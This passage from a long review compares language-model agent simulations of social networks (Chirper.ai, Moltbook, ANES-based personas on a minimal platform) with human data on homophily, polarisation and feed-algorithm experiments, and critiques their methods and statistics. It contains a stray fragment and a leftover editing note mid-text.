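| | Assortativity error | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.029–0.033 |
| | Changed stance, correct | 33.2% | 33.7% | 33.8–40.5% |
| Ukraine war | Modularity error | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.019–0.023 |
| | Assortativity error | 0.191 | 0.091 | 0.077–0.084 |
| | Changed stance, correct | 33.2% | 41.0% | 39.4–45.7% |
| US election (Bluesky) | Modularity error | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.016–0.024 |
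| | Assortativity error | 0.101 | 0.002 | 0.006–0.013 |
| | Changed stance, correct | 33.2% | 39.6% | 37.0–44.8% |

The language models did better than the equations on modularity in all three data sets, with a clear lead on COVID-19, but the equations did better on assortativity on Bluesky. The language models' results for opinion change are much weaker. Most users never change their stance, so a simulation that predicts no change can be right about 80–90% of all users. Among users who did change, the average language model was right 37.2%, 41.8% and 39.8% of the time on the three data sets, ahead of the equations by 3.6, 0.8 and 0.2 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three possible stances would be right 33% of the time. The best model on each data set beat this average language model, but it was a different model each time, and nobody could have known in advance which to choose.

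The good structural match is also somewhat weaker evidence of realism because the simulation starts from the real network. Gu and colleagues found that the best rewiring probability was 0.03 for Bluesky, 0.2 for COVID-19 and 0.5 for Ukraine. At 0.03, about 60 ties change in 2,000 steps, so most of the 1,000 users keep all their original contacts. A network that changes so little will resemble its starting point whichever model makes the changes. The best value also differs almost seventeenfold between data sets, and it can be chosen only by comparing the simulation with the real data.

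An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation* (Gu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), gives the raw values for the two Twitter data sets. The real COVID-19 network had a modularity of 0.71, and the simulated networks came close. Clustering matched less well, at 0.039 in the real network and 0.074 in the one simulated with ChatGPT.

Modularity close to the real network's is weak evidence that a model chooses contacts as people do, because models that often choose different people reach about the same modularity. When Gu and colleagues gave all five models the same decisions, two models picked the same contact to drop and the same one to add only about 30% of the time, yet the five produced networks with similar errors.

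It is also unclear what the assortativity figures measure. In a separate run on the COVID-19 data, Gu and colleagues report an average assortativity of −0.272. If this measured assortativity by opinion, users would be connected mostly to people who disagreed with them, which seems inconsistent with the clear communities in the same network. The figure is more plausible as degree assortativity, which is negative when popular accounts connect mainly to unpopular ones. If they computed that, the study tests how well the simulation reproduces communities but not homophily by opinion.

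### The friendship paradox

Several simulations report the friendship paradox among their agents, and this sounds like a demanding test because the pattern is so counterintuitive. It isn't. Popular people appear on many friend lists, so they count many times when one averages over friends. If friend counts have mean μ and variance σ², the average friend has

$$F = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

friends. This is larger than μ unless everyone has exactly the same number of friends. Purely random ties with a mean of 6.9 give 7.9, so a simulation shows the paradox even if its agents choose contacts by rolling dice.

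Follower counts on Larooij and Törnberg's platform have a standard deviation of at least 17, so the average followed account there has at least 49 followers, about seven times the mean follower count. For Twitter in 2012, the log-normal curve that Myers and colleagues fitted gives a factor of about 29. Some of that difference is due to scale, because a network of 500 accounts is too small to contain the rare, very widely followed accounts that raise the Twitter figure. The fair comparison is with many random samples of 500 accounts from the Twitter curve.

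### Do the agents write like the people they imitate?

Agents choose whom to follow partly by reading posts, so unrealistic text could distort the network. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tested only the text. They collected English and German tweets about US and German politics from the first half of 2023. Some were posts by members of the national parliaments, and others were replies by ordinary users. They asked a small model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, to reproduce what a particular person had written.

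Münker and colleagues gave one version of the model only a prompt, with the politician's name and party or examples of the user's earlier replies. They fine-tuned the other version by training it further on real tweets. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures the overlap of words and phrases with the real text on a scale from 0 to 1.

Fine-tuning raised the BLEU score for English replies from 0.019 with prompting alone to 0.239, but for German replies only from 0.005 to 0.021. The correlation between the sentiment of real and imitated English replies also rose, from 0.39 to 0.59. Münker and colleagues conclude that researchers should fine-tune the models and validate them in the language and setting of the simulation. Most generative social simulations, including the minimal platform, rely on prompting alone.

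Two replies can express the same opinion without sharing a phrase, so a low BLEU score is weaker evidence against the model than it may seem. Even if the same person answered the same tweet twice, the two answers would probably not overlap much. Scoring such repeat answers would show how much of the gap between the model's replies and the real ones is due to the model. The model was also much smaller than those used in most simulations.

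Münker and colleagues trained another model to predict whether a user would reply to a tweet. It was right 97.8% of the time in English and about 70% in German. They counted every tweet a user hadn't replied to as one the user had decided to ignore, although users never saw most of them. Telling tweets a user answered from tweets they never saw may be much easier than predicting whether they would reply to a tweet they had seen. These results don't test the three network patterns directly, but they suggest that a simulation that works in English may fail in German.

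### Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a platform similar to Twitter on which every user is an AI agent. A person creates an agent by writing a short description, and the agent then posts, searches, likes and follows on its own. The agents run on a pool of different language models, according to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026).

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network*, compared 65,856 of these agents with users of Mastodon, a network of independently run servers with mostly human users. The abstract gives the number of Mastodon users as over 117,000, but the data section gives 177,355, which fits the percentages in the same section. Zhu and colleagues found the agents by following links from recommended accounts, which favours well-connected agents, whereas the Mastodon sample was everyone who posted publicly on Mastodon's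 largest server in 2024.

Their comparisons with humans concern text:

- Posts by agents were 1.36 times as long and had 2.16 times as many different emojis.
- On average, 42% of an agent's posts disclosed something personal, such as age or job, against 23% for humans.
- Agents mentioned other accounts 8.37 times as often.
- Standard detectors of AI text could barely tell the two groups apart. All scored below 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

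Probably fewer than 10% of the mentions were invented, since about 2.4 million posts and comments contained a mention and only roughly 233,000 mentions were of accounts missing from the data. Zhu and colleagues also write that 99.83% of the mentions were invented, but that is the share of those 233,000.

Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, examined homophily among 32,000 English-speaking agents, using 7 million posts from April 2023 to May 2024. They measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the meaning of each agent's posts. Agents in the same community of the follow network were 1.22 times as similar as agents from different communities. Agents were also 1.91 times as likely to follow similar accounts, with similarity measured at the moment of following, before they could have influenced each other.

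The direction therefore matches human networks, but the size can't be compared with the Twitter figures, which measure similarity of party rather than of topic and style. The agents may also follow similar accounts without preferring them. They can search for posts by keyword, so an agent that writes about cats will mostly come across others that do, and following them at random would look like homophily.

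Partisan homophily would be hard to measure on this platform. Hashemi and Macy classified about a quarter of all agents as either liberal (7,185) or conservative (943). With that split, even random ties between these agents would give an E–I index of −0.59, the same as one of the two values calculated from the 2012 Twitter data.

### Influence, popularity and abuse on Chirper.ai

Hashemi and Macy also looked for social influence. Agents' posts drifted away from the descriptions their creators had given them, and connected agents became more similar the longer they had been connected, about six times as similar after a year. Connected agents also became more similar among the 4,805 agents that never had a description. Influence could explain this, but agents can also unfollow each other, so the ties that last a year may be the ones between agents that were similar all along. The language models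 could also pull all agents towards the same style, whether or not they are connected. Tracking unconnected pairs over the same months would help distinguish these explanations.

The evidence on attention inequality again gives only the direction. Hashemi and Macy describe the follower counts as heavy-tailed, as in human networks, with an odd spike at about 10 to 25 connections. Heavy-tailed counts can differ widely in inequality. For example, log-normal follower counts have a Gini coefficient of 0.71 when σ = 1.5 and 0.92 when σ = 2.5. Zhu and colleagues found that 76% of agents belonged to one large group in which every agent could reach every other through a chain of links. However, few of an agent's contacts were connected to one another, and they describe the network's shape as star-like.

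They also found that agents that often posted abusive content had more followers and more central positions than others. This is the closest that Chirper.ai comes to partisan amplification, but the resemblance is weak, because an abusive agent need not be partisan, and agents that post a lot may have both more followers and more abusive posts. Abusive posts received only 0.7% more comments than others, but those comments were much more often abusive, frequently because agents repeated the language of the post.

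Almost a third of the agents in Hashemi and Macy's data wrote at least one toxic post, according to an automatic classifier from Google. Most toxic posts came from the many moderately toxic agents, and studies of human users have found the same pattern. However, Hashemi and Macy report that toxic interactions are structured differently among agents than among humans. Conservative-leaning agents used more toxic language than liberal ones. That may reflect how the models represent conservatives, because the agents were not based on surveys or records of real conservatives.

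### Moltbook

Moltbook, a newer platform for AI agents, attracted a lot of attention in 2026. The news site The Decoder describes a study of it in *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*. The data include about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments by nearly 39,000 active authors. The researchers call the platform "socially hollow". They looked for but did not find socialisation, meaning lasting changes in an agent's behaviour that come from contact with other agents and go beyond what the model would do anyway.

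This seems to contradict the influence that Hashemi and Macy found on Chirper.ai. The results may differ because of the platforms, the models or the length of observation, or because the studies use different definitions. Agents that grow more alike because they share a language model would count as influencing each other in a simple comparison of neighbours, but not as socialised under the Moltbook study's definition. The finding does not cover party segregation or how unequally followers are spread. The article also overstates the scale of the evidence when it puts Moltbook orders of magnitude above Chirper.ai, since its data include 39,000 authors, fewer than the 65,856 agents that Zhu and colleagues collected.

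### Why an AI-only platform cannot show that agents stand in for people

To find out whether agents can replace people in an experiment, researchers have to build agents from particular people, give both the same choices and see whether they choose alike. Gu and colleagues come close, because their agents inherit the posts and contacts of real users. The agents on Chirper.ai, however, are characters that their creators made up, with popular themes such as AI, anime and cats, and nobody knows which human population they should resemble.

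A similarity between Chirper.ai and Twitter can therefore have many causes. Heavy-tailed follower counts arise wherever popular accounts are easier to find, whether the users are people, language models or simple programs. The differences are just as hard to interpret. Agents on Chirper.ai invent account names, but an ANES persona on a simulated platform can't if the program lets it choose only from real posts and authors.

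AI-only platforms do show how language models behave in large groups, which can't be inferred from a single model. Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between models can magnify their biases, create new ones or reverse their individual preferences. These effects do not change in proportion to group size. Piao and colleagues saw the same polarisation with 2,000 agents as with 1,000, but doubling a group is a weak test of whether size matters. A result from 500 personas could change at 50,000 because of the models alone, and a match with Chirper.ai would not show whether people would change in the same way.

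## How survey-based personas change the outcome

Each survey-based persona is based on one respondent's recorded answers, unlike the invented characters on Chirper.ai and Moltbook. A program has to turn those answers into sentences, and the choice of sentences matters a great deal. Michailidis and colleagues measured the effect by running the minimal platform with several versions of the same personas.

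### From survey answers to sentences

The ANES stores each answer as a number. A program looks up what the number means and writes a short sentence that addresses the language model as "you". The table shows the sentences for Michailidis and colleagues' example, a 32-year-old Californian, and the stage of the experiment at which they deleted each one.

| What the survey recorded | What the persona says | Deleted |
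|---|---|---|
| Gender, age, marital status, income, race, religion, state, education, sexual orientation | You are female, you are from California, and so on | Never |
| Ratings of 90 or more | You love Democrats, Joe Biden, scientists and journalists | First |
| Ratings of 10 or less | You hate Donald Trump, the NRA and Christian fundamentalists | First |
| Party | You are a strong Democrat | Second |
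| Vote in 2020 | You voted for Joe Biden | Third |
| Position from liberal to conservative | You consider yourself slightly liberal | Never |
| Most important problems | Health care, government and race relations | Never |
| Occupation and hobbies | Data analyst; wine tasting, art galleries and podcasting | Never |

The occupation and hobbies are probably a language model's guesses, as in the personas of Larooij and Törnberg.

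The program leaves out all ratings from 11 to 89. Townsfolk|

 

[Editing note: the marker just above, at the end of the last paragraph, is a typing slip. Please delete it and this note.]

Törnberg and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, reasoned that a lukewarm rating can count as "not salient". But the cut-offs separate people who barely differ. A respondent who rates Democrats 90 and Republicans 10 gets a persona with one sentence saying it loves Democrats and another saying it hates Republicans. A respondent who rates them 88 and 12 gets neither sentence, although the two respondents' partisan strengths are 0.80 and 0.76. The rule also keeps only extreme ratings, so someone who rates a dozen groups between 30 and 70 and Trump at 0 becomes a persona whose only stated feeling is hatred of Trump.

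The 2023 version derived the party sentence from the same ratings, by subtracting one party's rating from the other's. This identifies people who call themselves independent but clearly favour one side. However, "strong Democrat" then repeats much of the information in the love and hate lists. If Michailidis and colleagues kept that rule, deleting the lists reduces emphasis more than it removes information.

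If a survey respondent never discussed politics on social media, Törnberg and colleagues' program left the political sentences out of the persona and described hobbies such as fishing instead. But they then asked a language model to add plausible traits to each persona, and their prompt listed "specific political opinions" among the examples. The model could therefore put politics back into these personas.

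### Deleting politics in three steps

Michailidis and colleagues first deleted the love and hate lists from the personas, then also the party sentence, and finally the past vote. Even the most reduced personas kept their ideology, most important problems, demographics and hobbies.

Each persona answered a questionnaire before the agents interacted. The model received each question separately, along with the whole persona, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The first part asked the persona to rate both parties from 0 to 100. The feeling gap is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other. The second part asked whether members of each party are intelligent, honest, generous, hypocritical, selfish or mean. The third asked whether the agent would follow members of each party, or people who love or hate each party's leader.

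With full personas, the average feeling gap was 15 points larger than in the respondents' own survey answers. Deleting the lists brought the gap down to the survey's value. One likely reason is that the lists name people as well as parties. A Democrat who rates Trump 0 and the Republican Party 30 gets a persona that hates Trump but includes no rating of the party. The model has to infer that rating, and the persona's hatred of Trump probably lowers it.

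The lists had no effect on the other two parts. All Democratic agents called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents said the same about Democrats. The ANES has no comparable questions, so the size of the error is unknown, but hundreds of different people would hardly agree so completely. These answers softened only after Michailidis and colleagues deleted the party sentence.

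They then ran the platform with 500 agents for 5,000 steps, ten times for each setting. They used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.2. Because gpt-5.4-mini was expensive, they ran it with 200 agents for 2,000 steps. The main results come from gpt-4o-mini and a feed in which half the posts came from followed accounts and the other half was chosen to favour authors from the opposing party.

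| Persona | Feeling gap | Judgements of character, willingness to follow | Cross-party ties on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 points above the survey | As partisan as the scale allows, or nearly | Almost none |
| Without love and hate lists | Matches the survey | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Also without party | Below the survey | Less partisan | Largest rise; Republicans near the Twitter figures |
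| Also without past vote | Further below | Less partisan still | Democrats near the Twitter figures too |

The other models and a chronological feed gave consistent results. Average clustering did not change significantly in any version.

Deleting the same sentences only from the public biographies had little effect. An agent's own persona guides what it reposts, before it sees any biography. The agents writing the posts also still have fully partisan personas, so their politics remains visible in the text.

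### Why more cross-party ties can mislead

No version of the persona matched all the human data. The version with the right feeling gap had a segregated network, and the feeling gap was too small in versions where Democrats formed enough cross-party ties. Michailidis and colleagues therefore recommend using such deletions to measure how sensitive a result is, and warn against using them to find the correct persona.

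The match with Twitter may also be less meaningful than it looks. Michailidis and colleagues sort agents by the party of the survey respondent, but the reduced personas no longer name that party. A moderate Democrat who worries about crime and immigration may turn into an agent that behaves like a Republican. Suppose that all agents follow only their own side, but a share *e* of them have ended up on the wrong one. With two equal parties, the share of ties that appear to cross party lines is

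$$2e(1-e)$$

If *e* is one eighth, this gives 21.9%, close to the 21.5% among US legislators on Twitter. The network would look realistic even though no agent had become more tolerant. Some of the tolerance seems to be real, since 46.0% of Democratic agents with the most reduced personas said in the questionnaire that they would follow a Republican. To find out how much, researchers could label agents by the politics of their posts and recalculate the index.

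The same problem affects partisan amplification. The link between partisan strength and reposts weakened as the personas lost their political sentences. This was to be expected, because partisan strength comes from the respondents' party ratings, and the reduced personas give the model less and less information about those ratings.

The questionnaire's comparison with Halberstam and Knight is flawed in a different way, because it uses two different measures. Michailidis and colleagues compare the share of agents willing to follow an opponent (46.0% of Democrats and 22.4% of Republicans) with the share of followed accounts that belong to opponents on Twitter (33% and 20%). The greater reluctance of Republican agents also resembles the Twitter data for the wrong reason, because part of the Twitter gap comes from group size, which plays no role in a questionnaire.

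### Salience

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience, meaning how much a topic matters to a person. A survey asks everyone for a position on every topic, so someone who hasn't thought about the NRA for years still rates it. That rating becomes a sentence that the model reads at every step. Language models tend to write text that fits their prompt, so the sentence works like an instruction. Even "You never talk about politics" may backfire by bringing up the topic.

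To test whether other interests could weaken the influence of politics, Michailidis and colleagues told half of the agents that they love soccer and the other half that they hate it. Political segregation did not change in any version. Segregation by soccer increased unevenly as the political sentences were removed, but stayed far below political segregation.

The increase fits the salience explanation, because each remaining sentence should count for more when there are fewer of them. But a model might also give political sentences more weight than others, as Chang and colleagues found when they showed a model five traits at once. The platform may contribute too. Its headlines come from HuffPost, which covers politics far more than soccer, so an agent that loves soccer rarely has a soccer story to share. Running the same test with a sports news feed would show how much the supply of news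 matters.

Researchers could also test the salience explanation with the existing data. The ANES asks how often people discuss politics and how closely they follow it. If salience is the cause, personas should exaggerate most for respondents who care least about politics, because those people's positions gain the most weight. Equal exaggeration for political enthusiasts would suggest that the model is the cause. A second test would show an agent its political sentences in only some of its turns, in proportion to how often the respondent discusses politics. This would reduce the weight of the information without removing it.

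People's own words may be a better guide to what matters to them. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) uses the ANES's open-ended answers about what respondents like and dislike about the parties and candidates. It compares three kinds of personas: those built from demographics alone, those that add these answers, and those that also add what respondents named as the country's main problems. The personas then rate Jews, police, transgender people and scientists. But the design requires at least 100 words of such answers, and this and other conditions leave 1,982 of 8,280 people. This excludes people who have little to say about politics, for whom salience predicts the largest errors.

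### Personas as survey respondents

The idea of letting personas stand in for survey respondents is older than the simulated platforms. Argyle and colleagues argued for it in *Out of One, Many* (2022), where they gave GPT-3 short life descriptions based on real survey respondents and found that it reproduced many differences between groups. Its predicted votes had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with the votes people reported, but for independents who leaned towards neither party, the correlation was close to zero in 2020. Party probably explains both results, since most partisans vote for their own side and party alone is nearly enough to predict their votes. Argyle and colleagues claim only that the method reproduces the responses of groups, not those of individuals.

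In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT 3.5 could reproduce the ratings that later became love and hate lists. They gave it the age, gender, race, education, income, party, ideology and political interest of 7,530 ANES respondents, and asked it 30 times per person to rate 16 groups. The model's averages over the whole sample were close to the survey's, but within parties it exaggerated ratings of parties and ideological groups by 10 to 20 points, especially for Democrats.

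Their figures for the gap between the two parties explain part of what Michailidis and colleagues found. The average gap among partisans was similar in the survey (55.2 points) and the simulation (59.9 points). These personas had no love or hate lists, so they resemble the version that matched the survey in the later experiment. But the standard deviation was 31.4 points among people and only 16.1 among personas. If both sets of gaps were normally distributed, about 13% of real partisans would have a gap below 20 points, compared with less than 1% of simulated ones.

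The average feeling gap can therefore be right even if lukewarm partisans are missing. These partisans are probably the most willing to follow someone from the other party, so their absence could help explain why the network stayed segregated after the gap was corrected. Michailidis and colleagues could check whether these partisans are missing by comparing the spread of the gaps, as well as the average, with the survey.

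Bisbee and colleagues also estimated how each trait relates to each rating. Of these estimates, 48% differed significantly between the survey and the simulation, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. Personas with only political traits were about as accurate as full personas. Personas without political traits made much larger errors when rating parties, ideological groups, Muslims, and gays and lesbians, so removing politics from a persona would replace one error with another.

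When Bisbee and colleagues wrote the personas in the first person ("I am" instead of "You are"), the model exaggerated polarisation less, but its ratings were less accurate overall. They point out that people also exaggerate polarisation when they guess what others think. A model told "You are a strong Democrat" may be giving an outsider's idea of a Democrat. The personas on the minimal platform use the second person.

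Results can also change when a company updates its model. Bisbee and colleagues repeated a simpler prompt in June and July 2023 and compared the ratings with those from April. A 10-point difference in April corresponded to 9.3 points in June but only 7.5 in July, after OpenAI replaced the default version. At the July rate, a feeling gap of 60 points would shrink to 45, a change as large as the error that Michailidis and colleagues attribute to the lists. Judging by the June figure, some of the shrinkage is due to random variation.

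Newer models have not solved the problem of uniform partisans. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested GPT 5.4 and found that its simulated respondents still differed meaningfully from human ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that instructing personas to be diverse made opinions within each party even more uniform than with ordinary demographic personas, on every model and survey. In one case, all the personas gave the same answer on whether an atheist should be allowed to teach.

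Accuracy also depends on the question. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, with personas, models predict answers better on questions that divide people than on questions where most agree. Without personas, the reverse is true. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study of a European survey in which naming the country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. It also cites a review of 25 studies with mixed results. A persona can thus be useful for comparing countries but still describe differences between individuals badly.

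### Do richer personas help?

The effect of adding detail to a persona depends on where the detail comes from. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues found that personas' opinions became more skewed as a language model wrote more of the persona. One type of model-written persona predicted that the Democrats would win everywhere in the 2024 presidential election, which Trump won. The three deletions left the model-written occupations and hobbies in place, so some partisan cues may have survived in every version.

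In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues based their agents on posts by real X users. According to Michailidis and colleagues, additional political context made these agents more extreme, and they were more likely to caricature right-leaning users. Bisbee and colleagues found the strongest exaggeration among Democrats in their test, so which side is exaggerated more seems to depend on the model or the task.

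Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to how developers train the models, not to how prompts are worded. This seems to conflict with the experiment in which deleting sentences made a large difference. Both can be true if the persona determines which traits the model exaggerates and training determines how strongly. To separate these effects, researchers could give the same personas to a model before and after its later training and compare the feeling gaps.

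Michailidis and colleagues expect interviews to reduce the salience problem because people mention only what matters to them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues argue for building agents from people's detailed accounts of themselves. But interviews differ from survey personas in both length and content. Rewriting each interview as a flat list of positions would show which difference matters, since the list would keep the facts but lose the emphasis.

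*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) suggests caution about such gains. Nearly everyone rates some questions high and others low, so a model that knows only the average answer to each question can look accurate without knowing anything about the person. Once these averages were removed, full personas recovered only 2.2 to 4.4% of the variation in human answers, depending on the model and settings, compared with 0.6% for an empty persona. GPT-5 was at the bottom of that range, so a stronger model did not help. Feelings about political parties should be easier to predict than most answers, but the same check would be useful for them.

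### Separating the model from the persona

Even when a simulation matches people well, the persona may contribute little to the match. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared models with and without one fact about a respondent, such as marital status or attendance at religious services. Adding the fact raised the probability that the models gave to human answers by only about 0.6 to 1.5%. In the OLMo-3 model family, the version with additional instruction training gained more from these facts, but the version without it matched human answers better overall. Party affiliation was not among the facts tested and would probably produce a larger gain.

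On a simulated network, how much attention an agent gets can depend more on its model than on its persona. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) ran 214 simulations in which 20 to 40 agents on different models posted and commented on the same platform. They rotated the models among the personas, so the same persona ran on different models in different simulations.

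| Models on the platform | Variation in comments per post explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received 1.42 times their fair share of comments. Posts by the same persona averaged 8.9 comments when it ran on Mistral's Magistral Small and 11.5 when it ran on gpt-oss-20b. Writing style explains much of this. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a text 92% of the time, but the persona only 33% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. Once Roytburg and Ippolito accounted for style and length, the model and persona explained almost none of the remaining difference in comments.

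The personas came from AI agents on Moltbook, whose interests probably differ less than the politics of ANES respondents. Personas that love and hate opposite politicians might explain more of the attention. Even so, the experiment shows a limit of the minimal platform, which uses the same model for all agents in a run. Real users differ in how well and how vividly they write, which helps determine who becomes popular. Using a single model removes much of that variation, so popularity has to come from personas, timing and luck.

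### What researchers should report

Michailidis and colleagues end with a checklist for simulations that use personas:

1. Publish the full persona prompt and the rules that turned each survey answer into a sentence, including cut-offs.
2. Report the persona separately from what other agents see.
3. State which traits should steer behaviour and whether they should all count equally.
4. Delete parts of the persona one at a time and in combination, and test the differences across repeated runs.
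5. Try other ways of writing the same persona.
6. Compare the results with several human findings, and report the mismatches too.
7. Repeat the simulation with several models, and report how large the effect is as well as its direction.
8. Vary the part of the simulation that the conclusion is about.

The fourth point matters for Michailidis and colleagues' own result. If either the love and hate lists or the party sentence is enough on its own to make an agent partisan, deleting the first of them will have no effect and then deleting the other will have a large one, in whichever order they are removed. The large effect of the second deletion should therefore be attributed to both layers together, and they describe both as the main drivers.

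Larooij and Törnberg claim that the problems may lie in the architecture of social media. They tested different platform designs with the same personas, while Michailidis and colleagues tested different personas and kept the platform the same apart from using two feeds. Since the same platform can produce both a divided and a fairly mixed network, its architecture alone can't explain the division. Testing all four persona versions with all seven platform versions, at ten runs per combination, would take 280 runs. It would show whether a new feed that barely affects agents with lists of loves and hates has more effect on agents with milder personas.

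## Simulated platform changes and field experiments on people

A simulation can match a real network under current conditions and still respond wrongly when the platform changes. For example, users may be segregated because the ranking shows them mostly their own side or because they seek out their own side. The resulting networks can look identical, but removing the ranking will mix users only in the first case.

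Simulated platform changes are difficult to compare with experiments on people because the two usually measure different things. Most field experiments measure how warmly people feel towards the other political party. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, those feelings are part of the persona and stay fixed throughout a run. The simulation measures the shape of the follower network, which field experiments rarely record.

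### The six simulated changes

Larooij and Törnberg tested six changes that other researchers had proposed. Four of them alter only the five posts by strangers in each feed and leave the five posts from followed accounts alone:

- The chronological feed shows the newest posts first.
- The second feed reverses the popularity ranking, so that posts with few reposts appear more often.
- The third favours posts from the other party, and more strongly the further the author's politics are from the reader's.
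- The bridging feed favours posts with high scores for qualities such as empathy and reasoning. The scores come from Perspective API, a text-rating service run by Google's Jigsaw unit.

Of the other two changes, one hides the follower and repost counts, and the other hides the biography that an agent sees before deciding whether to follow someone. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Version | Offers to follow accepted | Average followers | Followers of the top account | Reposts of the top post |
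|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base platform | 73.6% | 6.9 | 203 | 243 |
| Chronological | 69.5% | 6.9 | 56 | 57 |
| Fewer popular posts | 74.2% | 7.4 | 132 | 121 |
| More from the other party | 77.1% | 6.9 | 188 | 181 |
| Bridging | 64.3% | 5.9 | 168 | 180 |
| Hidden counts | 81.5% | 8.4 | 190 | 169 |
| Hidden biographies | 68.5% | 6.1 | 192 | 200 |

All six changes lowered the two maximums. Even hiding biographies, which does not change the ranking, cut the top post from 243 reposts to 200, so a drop of that size is weak evidence that a change had any effect.

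### Chronological feeds

The chronological feed reduced attention inequality more than the other five changes, to the Gini coefficients of 0.51 and 0.73 already mentioned. Larooij and Törnberg argue that it does this by breaking the loop in which popular posts become more visible and therefore more popular.

Posts also drop out of the strangers' half of this feed quickly. Agents write a new post in about 46% of steps, so five newer posts push an older one out after roughly 11 steps, and only about 11 agents see it there. The top post still collected 57 reposts, so most must have come through the followed half. Under the popularity ranking, a successful post can keep reaching strangers until the run ends. The reversed ranking doesn't drop posts by age either, which may be why it flattened attention less than the chronological feed did.

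Homophily did not fall. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the link between partisan strength and attention grew stronger because extreme posts stand out more when nothing filters the feed. But the correlation could also rise without any change in what agents prefer. On the base platform, an agent one standard deviation more partisan than average has about 1.9 extra followers, and follower counts have a standard deviation of at least 17. If the counts under the chronological feed are roughly log-normal, a Gini of 0.51 implies a standard deviation of about 8.7. The same 1.9 followers would then give

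$$r \approx \frac{1.9}{17} = 0.11 \;\text{(base)}, \qquad r \approx \frac{1.9}{8.7} = 0.22 \;\text{(chronological)}$$

The correlation would double simply because a few lucky accounts no longer dominate follower counts. Larooij and Törnberg could check this by also reporting the extra followers per unit of partisan strength.

In the largest experiment on people, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

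The simulation measures only one of these outcomes, activity, and its result differs from the real one. Simulated agents posted or reposted in practically every turn under both feeds. They can't get bored and log off, so the simulation misses the clearest effect of the real change.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the network. In the summer of 2023, the researchers assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not significantly change their political attitudes or the kinds of accounts they followed. People who switched the other way moved towards conservative positions on current issues, and 11.7% of them followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological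 feed. Neither switch affected affective polarisation.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm leads users to follow new accounts, which they keep following after they turn it off. People who had chosen different feeds beforehand may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

This asymmetry complicates the comparison with the simulation. Larooij and Törnberg's chronological network formed without popularity ranking, whereas most people in the field experiments had built their networks while using an algorithmic feed. The closest human equivalent is the group that began on X's chronological feed, but these people already had networks when the experiment began, and the comparison of followed accounts covers only 556 of them. The feeds also differ, since X's chronological feed shows only followed accounts, while half of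 the posts in the simulated one come from strangers.

Some data on what X users saw agree with the simulation. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 1,836 reposts, against 453 in the chronological feed, so the algorithm directs attention to posts that are already popular. However, nobody measured what would happen to the concentration of followers if all users switched feeds.

In the simulation, a chronological feed strengthened the link between partisanship and attention, but on X it seems to show people less divisive content. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in X's algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological one. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that posts chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking left readers with a worse view of their political opponents than posts in the chronological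 feed. These results are compatible with the simulation because the simulated ranking only counts reposts, while X's algorithm selects posts for each user. The outcomes also differ, since the X results concern what readers see and the simulated result concerns who gains followers.

### Two models that disagree

Another kind of simulation produces the opposite result on segregation. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a model that doesn't use language models to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. Its six parameters control how many posts a user views, whose posts they are and how likely the user is to retweet them. In the simulated chronological feed, users see only posts from accounts they retweeted in the previous month, in proportion to how much those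 accounts post.

This change reduced segregation in every simulation. Modularity, a measure of division into communities, fell by 0.11 on average. Users also spread their retweets more evenly, but made an average of 1.5 fewer retweets each per month. When only a tenth of users switched, segregation still fell in 86% of simulations.

The two models produce different results because they use different recommenders. Pisani and colleagues' recommender shows users what similar users retweet, which reinforces communities, so removing it weakens them. Larooij and Törnberg's ranking counts only reposts, so removing it does not weaken communities.

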